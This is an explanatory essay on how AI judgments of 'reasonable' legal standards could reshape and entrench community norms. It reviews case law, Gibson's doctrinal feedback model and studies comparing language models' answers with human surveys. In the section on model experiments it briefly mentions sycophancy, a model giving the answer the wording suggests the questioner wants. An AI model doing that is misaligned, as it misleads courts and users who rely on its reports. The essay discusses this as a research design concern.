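# How AI Judgments Can Reshape and Entrench the Standards They Measure

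## Legal standards that follow community practice, and the loop that AI can close

Many legal rules depend on what people in a community ordinarily do, think or understand. Drivers must take the care that a reasonable person would take, advertisers must not mislead a reasonable consumer, and courts often read a contract by the ordinary meaning of its words. Judges have rarely had a good way to find out what ordinary people think. Some legal scholars now propose asking large language models, the AI systems that power chatbots and learn from very large collections of human writing. If people act on the answers, they can change the practices and opinions the answers were meant to describe.

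The contract case *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999) shows the difficulty that these scholars hope to solve. PepsiCo ran a television commercial for a promotion that let customers exchange points from drink packages for merchandise. The commercial offered a T-shirt for 75 points and a leather jacket for 1,450. At the end, a teenager landed a Harrier fighter jet beside a school bicycle rack, and a caption listed the jet at 7,000,000 points. Customers could also buy points for ten cents each. John Leonard raised about $700,000, sent PepsiCo a check with fifteen original points, and asked for the jet, which cost roughly $23 million. PepsiCo refused, and the dispute went before Judge Kimba Wood in New York.

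Wood had to decide what "an objective, reasonable person" would have understood the commercial to convey, and she held that no such person would have taken it for an offer. She argued from the commercial itself: the boy was an improbable pilot, no school would give a student's jet landing space, and the price was too good to be true. Her opinion, which the law professor Gregory Mark (2024) reprints in *Contracts Class Simulation*, cites no survey of viewers. Leonard wanted a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation", arguing that federal judges come from a narrow slice of society. Wood answered that courts commonly decide such questions without a jury. She also refused to let him find out how other viewers had responded. The possibility that others had read the commercial his way did not, she wrote, make the reading "any more or less reasonable". Her other grounds for ruling against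 him were that advertisements are generally not offers and that there was no signed writing. The Second Circuit affirmed for substantially her reasons in *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (2000).

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) treats the case as one in which the judge lacked a tool. Wood had to guess from her chambers what teenagers would think, whereas a judge today could ask language models to answer as members of the commercial's audience. The opinion only partly supports this reading, because Wood did lack a measurement but also held that the responses of actual viewers would not have helped. Britain's highest court took a similar position in 2014, as Kevin Tobia recounts in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*. The English name for the reasonable person is "the man on the Clapham omnibus", and Lord Reed wrote that testimony from real passengers on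 that bus "would be beside the point". An AI system can therefore measure a standard only to the extent that the standard is a fact about people.

### Descriptive, normative and hybrid standards

"Reasonable" is an open-textured standard, meaning that its wording is general and courts settle its content case by case. Tobia lists some questions that courts answer with it, including how long a contract offer stays open, when a buyer may still return a product, whether a criminal trial has taken too long and whether a lawyer's fee is too high. No legislature could set the right figure for every such case in advance, and a figure that suited one year's technology might not suit the next. There are also reasons to tie the standard's content to lay opinion. Arbel notes that people can more easily follow and trust a law they understand, and that ordinary people know things about daily life that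 officials do not. The drawback is that a judge can pass off a personal intuition as common sense.

Arbel sorts these standards by the kind of question a court has to answer. A descriptive standard concerns what people in fact do or think. Arbel's example is the reasonable consumer in advertising law. A label is misleading if ordinary buyers would misread it.

A normative standard concerns what people ought to do. The usual example is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Let P be the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause, and B the burden of preventing it. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

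B < P × L.

If a precaution costs $200 and would remove a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 loss, omitting it is negligent because the expected loss is $500. The inequality does not depend on how many other people take the precaution.

Courts usually apply negligence law as a hybrid standard that covers both what a reasonable person would do and what that person should do. Tobia found the same mixture in ordinary judgment. Participants put the average period for returning a product at four weeks and the ideal period at six, and on average they judged five weeks to be legally reasonable. Their answers also fell between the average and the ideal in other areas, such as construction delays and interest rates. Which standards count as hybrids is open to dispute. Tobia includes even the reasonable consumer standard, because whether people are typically misled is only part of what courts consider.

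An earlier opinion by Hand (1932), *The T.J. Hooper*, is the classic statement of how practice bears on negligence. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The masters of the two tugs heard no forecast because their own radios were broken and the owner had not supplied any. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with receivers, so the owner could point out that the trade had not generally adopted them.

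Hand did not accept this as final. In most cases, he wrote, reasonable prudence is the same as common prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may be too slow to take up new equipment. Courts ultimately decide what the law requires, and some precautions are so pressing that even universal neglect is no excuse. A good receiver cost little and would have picked up the warning, so the tugs were at fault. Lawyers often cite the opinion for courts' power to condemn a universal practice, but Hand did not need that power to decide the case. He found "no custom at all" on receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. The federal statute on ships' radios, as Hand noted, covered only transmitters, for calling for help, so the requirement to carry a receiver came from the loosely worded duty of prudence.

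An accurate survey of tug owners in 1928 would have found that most did not supply radios for their tugs. Hand could treat that finding as evidence of what reasonable care required and still hold that the owners had not taken reasonable care. A court that treated the finding as the standard itself would have had no ground for that holding.

### Where a language model gets its picture of what people think

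In pretraining, one stage of training a language model, developers feed the model a vast body of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each error they adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Nobody needs to mark the text as true, fair or reasonable, as Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) explain in *Majoritarian Signals*. According to Arbel, one version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, about 214 tokens for each parameter. The model cannot memorize so much text word for word, so training compresses it into general patterns, including patterns in how people talk about carelessness, consent and fairness.

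Common patterns shape the predictions more than rare ones do. Arbel calls this a "majoritarian bent" and considers it an advantage for simulating a reasonable person. But the majority is one of texts, so people who write more have more influence on the predictions.

Post-training then changes how the model answers. In one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model toward the ones raters prefer. According to Arbel, this pushes the model further toward widely held preferences. It also adds the developer's own aims, such as politeness and safety, to what the model learned from ordinary writing. An answer about what people think therefore has at least two sources, and the user cannot see how much each contributed.

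Finally, the training text ends at a cutoff date, so the model reflects a community's norms only up to that date and becomes outdated as they change. Arbel calls this gap a "democratic lag" and asks whether anyone should judge negligence in 2025 with a model whose training text stops before the pandemic or the #MeToo movement. Web search can add later pages to an answer, but the model still judges with parameters trained on text from before the cutoff.

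Older instruments also become outdated. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a 25-year-old consumer survey. New surveys take time and money, so a cheap substitute is attractive. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren want courts to treat the dominant patterns in AI models as evidence, with safeguards, for standards such as reasonable care, ordinary meaning and originality in copyright. They add that careless use could entrench historical bias.

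### The loop in four steps

In these proposals a model is chiefly an instrument for reading a standard that exists apart from it. But an instrument that sellers, customers, lawyers and judges all consult can also act on the thing it reads. The refund period serves as an illustration:

1. A model reports the standard. Someone asks how long a buyer may reasonably take to return an online purchase, and the model answers four weeks, the most common figure in its snapshot.
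2. People and institutions take the report up. Sellers write four weeks into their terms, customers stop asking for more, and a judge with no better evidence relies on the figure. The weight they give to the answer is its uptake.
3. Conduct and opinion shift. Shops that used to allow six weeks cut the period to four, and some that allowed two extend it.
4. Later measurements and training data record the shift. A new survey finds that four weeks has become more common. The next model learns from the revised terms and the judge's decision, and again answers four weeks.

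This sequence can happen without anyone making a mistake or acting in bad faith. By the end, the model's answer fits the community's practice better than it did at the start, partly because the community has followed it. Checking the answer against current practice would then confirm it, but wouldn't show how much of the match came from accurate measurement and how much from the model's influence.

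The loop can also break at any step. Users may ignore the model, a judge may ask for a fresh survey, or developers may keep AI-influenced text out of the next training set. How strong each link is remains an empirical question. The general pattern can occur without AI. The legal scholar James Gibson uses the term "doctrinal feedback" for practice that departs from a legal standard and then becomes part of it.

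The third step does not require a change in conduct. Tobia points out that a standard based on common practice can refer either to what people actually do or to what they believe is common, and these may differ. Jurors who have heard that four weeks is normal may apply that belief even though shops in their town still allow six.

### Homogenization, freezing and entrenchment

Three effects of the loop are easy to confuse. Homogenization means that people or communities differ less from one another at a given time. Freezing means that a norm changes more slowly over time or stops changing. A norm can show either of these two effects without the other. To illustrate this, the figures give the number of weeks that two imaginary towns, A and B, each consider reasonable for a refund.

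| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization without freezing | A 2, B 6 | A 4, B 4 | A 5, B 5 |
| Freezing without homogenization | A 2, B 6 | A 2, B 6 | A 2, B 6 |

A norm is entrenched when it has become hard to change, whether or not it is widely shared. A norm may stay the same for years only because nobody has had a reason to change it, and then change at the first serious complaint. An entrenched norm would survive the complaint, even if only town A held it. A researcher can detect homogenization by comparing groups on one date and freezing by measuring the same group repeatedly, but can detect entrenchment only when something challenges the norm.

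### Why descriptive standards are more exposed

The refund figures also show why the kind of standard matters. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reasonable period R is a weighted mixture of the average period A and the ideal period I:

R = wA + (1 − w)I,

where w is the weight on common practice, between 0 and 1. Tobia does not claim any fixed weight, but w = ½ happens to reproduce the participants' answers: an average of four weeks and an ideal of six give five. Now let reliance on AI answers pull the average down to three weeks while the ideal stays at six. With equal weights the reasonable period falls to four and a half weeks. Under a purely descriptive standard (w = 1) it falls from four weeks to three, the full amount of the shift. Under a purely normative one (w = 0) it stays at six.

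A descriptive standard has no reference point outside the community, so once enough people have changed their minds, the new opinion is the correct answer. The Hand formula does have an outside reference point, at least for physical risks. People may well ask a model to estimate P and L, and the model may be wrong, but a forecast that understates a March gale does not change the gale's strength, and sunken barges would be evidence of the error.

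Some normative standards offer less protection against the loop because their ideal comes from the community. Tobia describes theories on which reasonable care means care that satisfies a community's values, without reference to its average conduct. Such a standard is fully normative (w = 0), but if AI answers change what people value, the ideal, I, changes too.

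## Feedback in legal standards before AI

Courts based standards on community practice long before language models existed, and those standards could drift. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) sets out a general model of how this happens. Doctrinal feedback occurs only when legal doctrine refers to what people actually do and their conduct consistently departs from what the doctrine requires. Courts then treat the departure as ordinary conduct, and the standard shifts.

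### A speed limit that follows the traffic

An ordinary speed limit of 55 miles per hour stays at 55 even if everyone drives at 70, unless a legislature changes it. Gibson imagines a limit that continually resets to the average speed of the cars that passed in the last 24 hours. This limit stays the same if drivers on average keep to it, but gradually rises if they consistently drive slightly faster and falls if they drive slightly slower.

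Many real standards lie between these extremes. A law requiring "safe" speeds might take account of how people usually drive and also of studies linking speed to accidents. Gibson expects the accident studies to limit the feedback. He gives no formula, but the weighted mixture from the refund example can illustrate the point. Let L be today's limit, d the amount by which drivers exceed it, I the speed that the accident studies recommend, and w the weight on practice. Tomorrow's limit is then

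L′ = w(L + d) + (1 − w)I.

If w = 1, the limit rises by d every day and never settles. If w is less than 1, it settles at I + wd/(1 − w). Suppose the studies recommend 55 miles per hour and drivers always go 4 over the limit. The limit settles at 59 if the studies and practice get equal weight, and at 91 if practice gets nine-tenths of the weight. Even a little weight on the studies eventually stops the limit from rising, but keeping it near the safe speed takes much more.

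### Why uncertainty leads people to do too much or too little

Gibson uses a 1984 study by John Calfee and Richard Craswell on compliance with uncertain rules to explain why people would depart from a standard. Suppose that police radar sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low. A man taking his wife to the hospital to give birth gains a lot by speeding, and the radar may miss him, so he speeds. A driver who is in no hurry and would lose his license with one more ticket stays well under the limit, because he could get a ticket for driving at the limit if the radar reads too high.

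Calfee and Craswell generally expect people to undercomply when they gain substantially from doing so and have a good chance of escaping liability. They expect people to overcomply when meeting the standard still leaves a risk of large costs and extra caution costs little. Suppose someone already takes reasonable care but faces a 2 percent chance that a jury will mistakenly award $50,000 against them. A further precaution costs $200 and cuts that chance to 1 percent, which saves them $500 in expected liability, so they take it. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier Hand formula example, but this precaution prevents a mistaken verdict rather than an accident, so the $200 is a waste for society even though it benefits the person who spends it.

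Calfee and Craswell assumed that people are neutral about risk. Gibson adds that people who dislike risk, or who exaggerate their chance of being caught, will be even more cautious. Setting the legal standard below the ideal could bring overcautious people to the ideal if the standard were fixed, but Gibson doubts this remedy because a standard that incorporates common practice would start rising again.

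### How an unneeded test becomes the standard of care

Gibson's main example is a physician treating a patient with a swollen lymph node. After a physical examination and x-rays, she is nearly certain that the patient has an infection and needs only antibiotics and a later check. But there is a small chance of cancer, and if she misses it, a jury might find her negligent. She therefore orders an ultrasound that she considers unnecessary. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes common practice, and courts that judge care by common practice will come to require it. An ultrasound then no longer exceeds the standard, so next time she may order a biopsy as well. Gibson concedes that other factors also shape negligence law, since otherwise everyone would take extreme precautions.

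Medicine fits the model because courts defer to custom in malpractice cases far more than in other negligence cases. Hand was willing to second-guess the custom of a whole industry in *The T.J. Hooper*, but courts have mostly declined to do the same with the medical profession. One federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of evidence about whether a treatment worked, because the legal question was whether the treatment departed from accepted practice.

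Physicians also have several reasons to provide too much care. Most earn a fee for each service, and insurance usually covers the patient's bill. They overestimate their chance of being sued by a factor of three, according to research that Gibson cites. In a survey of six specialties, more than nine in ten physicians said they sometimes or often practiced defensive medicine, which is care they provide because they fear lawsuits, not because they think the patient needs it. Physicians may exaggerate in such surveys, but Gibson cites other kinds of research that also found the practice.

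Gibson uses the model to challenge Richard Posner and Richard Epstein's well-known argument that courts should defer to custom when people deal with each other by agreement. Epstein thought this especially true of people who deal with each other repeatedly, since they have good reason to develop efficient habits. Gibson answers that physicians are a close community of this kind, and that their closeness helps wasteful habits spread. Physicians watch their peers, and each one who adopts a habit makes it easier for others to set aside their doubts.

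### The case of electronic fetal monitoring

Gibson draws evidence from electronic fetal monitoring, the most common procedure in American obstetrics. The monitor continuously records a fetus's heart rate during labor, through an ultrasound device on the mother's abdomen or an electrode on the fetus's scalp. The older method is to listen at intervals with a stethoscope. Obstetricians hoped that continuous recording would reveal a lack of oxygen in time to deliver the baby before it suffered brain damage.

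Fetal monitors entered clinical practice around 1970, before anyone had rigorously tested them. The researcher who ran the first randomized trial, in 1976, wanted figures that would persuade reluctant mothers to accept monitoring, but to his surprise, the monitors did not improve outcomes. Later trials found them no better than the stethoscope at preventing death or lasting injury. The only consistent benefit was fewer seizures in newborns, and preliminary follow-up studies suggested that these seizures did no lasting harm. Two studies led by one researcher did report fewer deaths. Critics faulted the design of one, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the other's result "statistically unstable" because one fewer death in the comparison group would have changed its significance.

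Monitoring also led to more cesarean deliveries. One research team estimated that obstetricians would perform 2,324 needless interventions for every one that might prevent a case of cerebral palsy. Yet monitoring kept spreading even as the evidence against it accumulated. Obstetricians used it in 43 percent of US births in 1980, 62 percent in 1988, almost 75 percent in 1992 and 85 percent in 2002.

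Gibson attributes much of this persistence to the law. In 1981 an Oklahoma jury returned the largest malpractice award in the state's history against a doctor who had not used a monitor. A 1987 research review described monitoring as the generally accepted standard of care. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises on US health policy, concluded that fear of liability was at least partly responsible for the continued use of monitors. Some physicians who publicly defended the stethoscope admitted they would keep using monitors.

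The evidence better explains why monitoring lasted than why it began. Early adopters had medical reasons to expect a benefit, manufacturers promoted the machines, and Gibson acknowledges that their spread during a wave of malpractice suits does not prove that the suits caused it. He also looked for a second round of feedback in newer techniques, such as sensors that measure the fetus's oxygen supply, but these had not spread through ordinary practice by 2008. The case therefore shows one round of feedback followed by entrenchment, rather than a standard that keeps rising. Entrenchment can also limit which cases reach court, since no court can approve leaving out a monitor if obstetricians always use one.

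### Gibson's limits on the theory

Gibson does not claim that every standard based on practice will drift, and his model cannot predict when enough people will depart from a standard in the same direction to move it. For example, some drivers like risk and others avoid it, so their departures may cancel out. Outside medicine, judges can also reject a custom, as Hand did. Gibson suggests that feedback may also explain overcautious warning labels and increasingly generous accommodations for disabled employees, but he offers these as simplified examples for others to investigate.

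He also expects feedback to spread only precautions that are wasteful but not dangerous, because he thinks no physician would perform a dangerous procedure to avoid a lawsuit. His own example casts some doubt on this. The monitor itself may be harmless, but it leads to more surgery, and more than one in seven unscheduled cesareans results in complications.

A higher standard may not be bad. In the most extensive study that Gibson cites, only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients filed a claim, so the actual threat of liability is weaker than it should be. Physicians' exaggerated fears may make up for this, though Gibson says that would be "pure happenstance". But the researchers who counted these injuries defined negligence by customary care. If feedback had already raised customary care above the sensible level, they counted some adequate treatment as negligent. Gibson concludes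 that it is probably impossible to separate custom distorted by feedback from custom based on sound clinical judgment, a difficulty similar to the one in the refund loop.

### Do expectations of privacy follow court rulings?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts police searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether the police invaded an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Many judges and scholars have called this test circular, because people may expect only as much privacy as courts have told them they have. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and a court that relied on their expectations would have nothing left to protect. The Court said that judges should ask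 a normative question in such a case.

Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether opinion follows rulings in this way, using surveys from before and after *Riley v. California*. In that case, the Supreme Court held unanimously on June 25, 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the cell phone of someone they have arrested. Lower federal courts had often allowed such searches without one. The ruling surprised lawyers and led the evening news on two national networks, so if rulings do change public opinion, this one was unusually likely to do so.

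A survey firm recruited adult US citizens in four waves, matched to the census on age, sex, race and ethnicity. Participants imagined the police arresting someone, and considered eight ways of searching the person's phone and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in a car. They rated whether the person should expect each search, and the researchers converted these ratings into a privacy score from 1 to 5. Participants also said whether the Constitution required a warrant for each search.

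| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Expected privacy, phone searches (1–5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches that participants thought required a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Expected privacy, physical searches (1–5) | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |

Expectations about phones rose slightly in the week after the ruling but had returned to their earlier level a year later. The timing of the survey explained less than half of 1 percent of the variation in answers about phones. Expectations about physical searches did not change significantly, and views on related matters such as GPS tracking did not shift toward privacy. The rise came entirely from the 40 percent who said they had heard of the ruling. They thought 77 percent of the phone searches required a warrant, compared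 with 68 percent among everyone else in the same survey wave.

At the end of the last three surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Answers shifted much more than before. Among people who had not known of the ruling, the share of searches they thought required a warrant rose from 67 to 84 percent, and the privacy score rose from 2.83 to 3.67. The researchers suspected that participants were partly repeating what the survey had just told them. They considered the repeated questions a poor test of circularity, since most people do not hear a ruling summarized just before being asked their opinion.

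The study has other limits. *Riley* expanded privacy, and people may respond differently to a ruling that reduces it. Participants already thought that about two-thirds of the phone searches required a warrant, so a ruling in the other direction would have had more room to change their minds. Two years is also too short to rule out a slow change over decades as people get used to new police practices. Kugler and Strahilevitz think such a change is unlikely to matter much, because most people never see the police methods in question.

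Still, the findings count against the idea that public norms readily follow official statements. Even a clear, surprising and widely reported ruling had only a small and brief effect on what people expected. Obstetricians saw colleagues using monitors every day and faced lawsuits if they didn't use them, whereas most people who heard about *Riley* had no reason to act on it. The comparison suggests that feedback depends less on an institution's authority than on how often people encounter its message and the consequences of ignoring it. How the message is presented may matter too. Kugler and Strahilevitz describe research by Katerina Linos and Kimberly Twist, who found that one-sided news coverage moved people toward the Supreme Court's position. The effect largely disappeared when the coverage also included arguments against the decision.

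### What AI changes

In Gibson's model, the standard follows what people do, so it drifts only if their conduct departs from it. When an AI model reports the practice, an error in the report can start the loop by itself. Suppose the self-adjusting speed limit relies on a sensor that reads 2 miles per hour too low. Drivers obey the 55 limit exactly, but the sensor records 53, so the limit drops to 53. They obey again, and it drops to 51. The limit keeps falling even though Gibson's second condition is not met, since nobody has driven faster or slower than the law required.

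Courts also made mistakes about common practice before AI. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court heard undisputed testimony that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. A later analysis cited by Gibson indicated that many did. But that mistake came from the witnesses in one case, and witnesses elsewhere might have erred in the other direction or not at all. If many courts, companies and customers ask the same model, they can all receive the same error, which will not average out as different drivers' departures might.

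People can also get AI answers constantly and at little cost. News of *Riley* reached a minority of the public, and its effect faded within a year. A chatbot can describe what is normal each time someone drafts a contract, requests a refund or wonders whether to complain. That is less like hearing about a ruling once on the news and more like the end of Kugler and Strahilevitz's survey, where people learned of the ruling just before answering. The larger shift measured there may have come partly from people repeating what they had just been told, and it may not have lasted. But when someone consults a chatbot before each decision, each new answer can affect what they do even if they have forgotten the last one.

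## What a language model reports when asked for a community's standard

Like the faulty speed sensor, a language model can make the same error every time it reports a community's standard. It can also make errors that vary by chance. Let S be the community's own view, b the error that recurs in every answer, and e the error that varies from one answer to the next. The model's reading is then

M = S + b + e.

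Both errors can hurt someone who relies on a single answer. Over thousands of users, however, e tends to average out while b remains, so b is the part the loop can spread. To estimate b, researchers have to ask models and people the same questions.

### Model sessions as experimental subjects

Arbel did this by repeating, on models, three experiments that other scholars had run on people. Asking a model directly what is reasonable would not have worked. The model might repeat the Hand formula from legal textbooks in its training text, which would show nothing about ordinary judgment. It might also give the answer that the wording suggests the questioner wants, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, showing a model two versions of an accident side by side hints that the answers should differ.

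The solution relies on the models' programming interfaces, where each session starts with no memory of any other. Arbel treats every session as a separate participant and gives it only one version of a story, so the model can't adjust its answer to create a contrast. Arbel then measures the difference between the average answers to the two versions, so it matters less whether a model's 6 out of 10 means the same as a person's. In one set of runs, the prompt also assigned a persona, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democratic. In another, the model answered in its default voice as a helpful assistant.

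The experiments produced nearly 10,000 simulated judgments from eight models by different developers, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. One weakness of the method is that the human studies had already been published, so their findings may have been in a model's training data. Using separate sessions cannot prevent this, and Arbel concedes that such leakage remains possible.

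### Negligence, consent and a hidden fee

In the original negligence experiment, the law professor Christopher Jaeger asked people to judge someone who had skipped a precaution before an accident. He varied whether 90 or 10 percent of people took the precaution and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. Under the Hand formula only the cost should matter, but participants cared much more about what others did. Arbel gave the same stories to seven of the models, and all except Gemini 2.5 Pro also weighted custom more heavily than cost.

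The consent experiment came from Roseanna Sommers, also a law professor. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more fully in that case. Legal doctrine would predict less consent there. On each question, seven of the eight models shifted in the same direction as people.

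The models therefore mostly got the direction of these effects right, but got the sizes wrong. The figures for models come from the runs with personas.

| Change in average rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, when the skipped precaution is common (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Negligence, when the skipped precaution is cheap (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| Importance of the lie, when it concerns points (7-point scale) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
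| Consent, when the lie concerns points (7-point scale) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

Custom moved the models' negligence scores almost twice as much as it moved people's. A model that learns that a practice has become common may judge departures from it more harshly than the community would, which would strengthen the loop. But the models exaggerated the effect of cost even more, so custom outweighed cost by about 4.5 to 1 among people and only 2.2 to 1 among models. The human ratio is imprecise because the cost effect among Jaeger's 99 participants was too small to distinguish from zero. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned the textbooks' emphasis on cost, or that people do care somewhat about cost and Jaeger's study was too small to show it.

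The models rated consent lower than people did, and the type of lie affected their ratings less. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the customer's consent at 3.68 on average when the clerk lied about the item and 4.72 when the clerk lied about the points. The models' averages were 2.08 and 2.42. A court asking whether ordinary people would see consent in the second case would find people's average slightly above the midpoint and the models' far below it. Arbel suspects that safety training makes models cautious about consent, but the experiment could not test this.

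Arbel's third experiment used a survey by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers about a consumer who hears that a service has no fees and then discovers a $2.99 charge in the fine print. Respondents rated how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Ordinary and legally trained respondents had both given that same order, so the match does not show whose view the models reflect. Five models came closer overall to the ordinary respondents and three to the legally trained ones, a split that chance could easily produce. On average, the models rated the fee less fair than ordinary people did.

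Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter than how much it matters. That is useful to a regulator who wants to know which of two labels misleads more people. But many open-textured standards require an amount, such as a number of weeks for a refund, and the models did worst on amounts.

The personas also make the results look better than an ordinary user should expect, since few people ask a chatbot to answer as a particular kind of person. Without personas, custom outweighed cost by only about 1.3 to 1. About 73 percent of the ratings for how much the lie about points mattered were at the top of the scale, compared with 42 percent when the models had personas.

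### Twenty-five questions about amounts

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked for amounts directly. The researchers, who work in computer science and law at Duke University, used Tobia's 13 questions and added 12 of their own. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one. They then put the questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each. They gave people and models the same instruction to imagine judging in a legal setting, but also told the models to give a number without reasoning.

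The models' answers differed from people's in their overall distribution on 23 of the 25 questions. On 19 questions the models leaned higher or lower than people, though in most of these cases the two sets of answers overlapped heavily. Patel and colleagues therefore conclude that models broadly track human judgment, and they write that no average was wildly different. That is hard to square with some of the medians they report:

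| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

For detention, the model may have reported a legal rule instead of people's opinion. US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order, and that number appears throughout legal writing. Probably few survey respondents knew it.

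Patel and colleagues think these gaps may reflect a bias toward governments and corporations. Other answers in the same survey suggest the opposite. The models gave lower figures than people did for an acceptable city fee for a demonstration permit, number of data breaches at a technology company, and cost overrun by a builder. The researchers did not design the questions to detect such a bias, and they call for a more targeted test.

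They also compared the models with different groups of people. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly more similar to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a bachelor's degree. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity was 0.706 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for people without one. These differences are consistent but small, and the human groups differed significantly on only three questions. One of the three was about a lawyer's hourly fee, and on that question every company's models were closer to the better-educated group.

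The survey included the refund question from the earlier illustration. The models tended to give shorter periods than people did. When a model's answer was paired at random with a person's, the model's was longer 41 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The models' answers also varied less, typically falling one week from the median, compared with two weeks for people's answers. If sellers adopted the models' answers, refund periods would become shorter and more alike.

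These results are for models from 2024 and 2025 that were told to leave any reasoning out of their answers. Newer models, or the same ones without that instruction, may give different numbers.

### Why models agree more than people do

The narrow spread of refund periods was typical. Patel and colleagues measured how far answers usually fell from the median. Across 22 questions, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, equally close on 4 and further apart on 5. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, the models almost always answered 24 hours. For the price of a demonstration permit, they answered exactly $50 at least half the time, while people's answers typically fell $75 from their median. The researchers describe this clustering as treating a standard like a rule. But the models' answers on immigrant detention varied far more than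 people's, though nearly all were higher.

Pooling 20 answers from each of 26 models makes it unclear whether the agreement comes from each model repeating itself or from different models giving the same answer. Patel and colleagues cite other research that found both patterns in open-ended writing. They attribute the similarity between models to overlapping collections of web text and similar designs and training methods.

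Majority bias contributes too. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren illustrate it with an experiment they ran with several colleagues. They trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures, each showing either two or ten circles, then asked it for 1,000 new ones. It produced some pictures with other numbers of circles, but it produced two and ten much more often. The frequencies in its training data still shaped its output, even though it had learned to make new images.

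That generator at least preserved both common values, but a chatbot can lose one. Suppose 60 percent of the relevant texts give four weeks as a reasonable refund period and 40 percent give six. A model that picks its answer at random in proportion to the texts will give six weeks to four users in ten. A model that always picks the most probable answer will give four weeks to everyone, so the minority view disappears from its reports. Developers can adjust this randomness, but Patel and colleagues left it at the default setting and still got the same answer nearly every time on several questions, so the models themselves must have assigned most of the probability to one number.

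People write about some things more than others, so even a perfect record of the training text would not be a record of conduct. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren describe an older program that extracted facts from text and found the fact that a person may have eyes about 625 times as often as the fact that a person may have a spleen. They add that modern models can partly correct for such gaps from context. The same problem could affect standards of care. People have little reason to write about shops that refund customers without fuss, while disputes over refusals fill review sites and court records.

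### How old the snapshot is

A model's cutoff date understates the age of its picture of the world, since the training text includes material written many years earlier. Suppose the refund period that people consider reasonable grows by r weeks a year, and the texts that shape the model's answer are on average a years old. If nothing else is wrong, the recurring error is

b = −ra.

If the standard period grows by a quarter of a week each year (r) and the training text is eight years old (a), the model reports a period two weeks too short. Models trained on similar text share this error, which is always toward the older standard. If the standard is not changing, r is zero and the age of the text causes no error. A model's agreement with people on a stable question is therefore little evidence of how well it will do on a changing one.

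This is the mechanism behind democratic lag. Arbel bases this claim on how training works but does not measure the effect, and advises against using models where attitudes are changing quickly. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren offer some evidence from images. When asked for pictures of judges in 2022, an image generator showed women only 3 percent of the time, although more than a third of US judges were women. Old training data alone may not explain so large a gap. A model that lagged would show the share of women from some earlier year, whereas a model biased toward the majority could exaggerate the male majority in any year's data.

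Developers can also push a model away from its training text. Google adjusted its Gemini image generator to show more variety in race and gender, and it then produced pictures of Black US Founding Fathers. The same product could therefore lag behind the community's standard on one topic and depart from it in another direction on a different topic, depending on which topics its developer had worked on.

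To isolate the effect of outdated training text, researchers would have to ask models with different cutoff dates the same questions and compare the answers with surveys from different years. Patel and colleagues compared people and models at one point in time, so the gaps they found may combine outdated text with every other source of error. They plan to repeat the survey of models over time. They also used Tobia's questions, which people first answered for an article published in 2018, so researchers could check whether the models' answers are closer to the older responses or the newer ones.

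### The dispute over using models as legal evidence

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren acknowledge most of these defects and still want courts to consider what models report. They point out that dictionaries go out of date and disagree with each other, surveys can use unrepresentative samples, and experts speculate. They argue that a new source of evidence does not have to be perfect if it adds something to these. They also rely on the adversarial process, in which an opponent could demand to know which model a party used, how the party worded the prompt and how many unhelpful answers it threw away. Common usage also comes close to settling some legal questions. For instance, a trademark loses protection once the public uses it as the ordinary name for a type of product.

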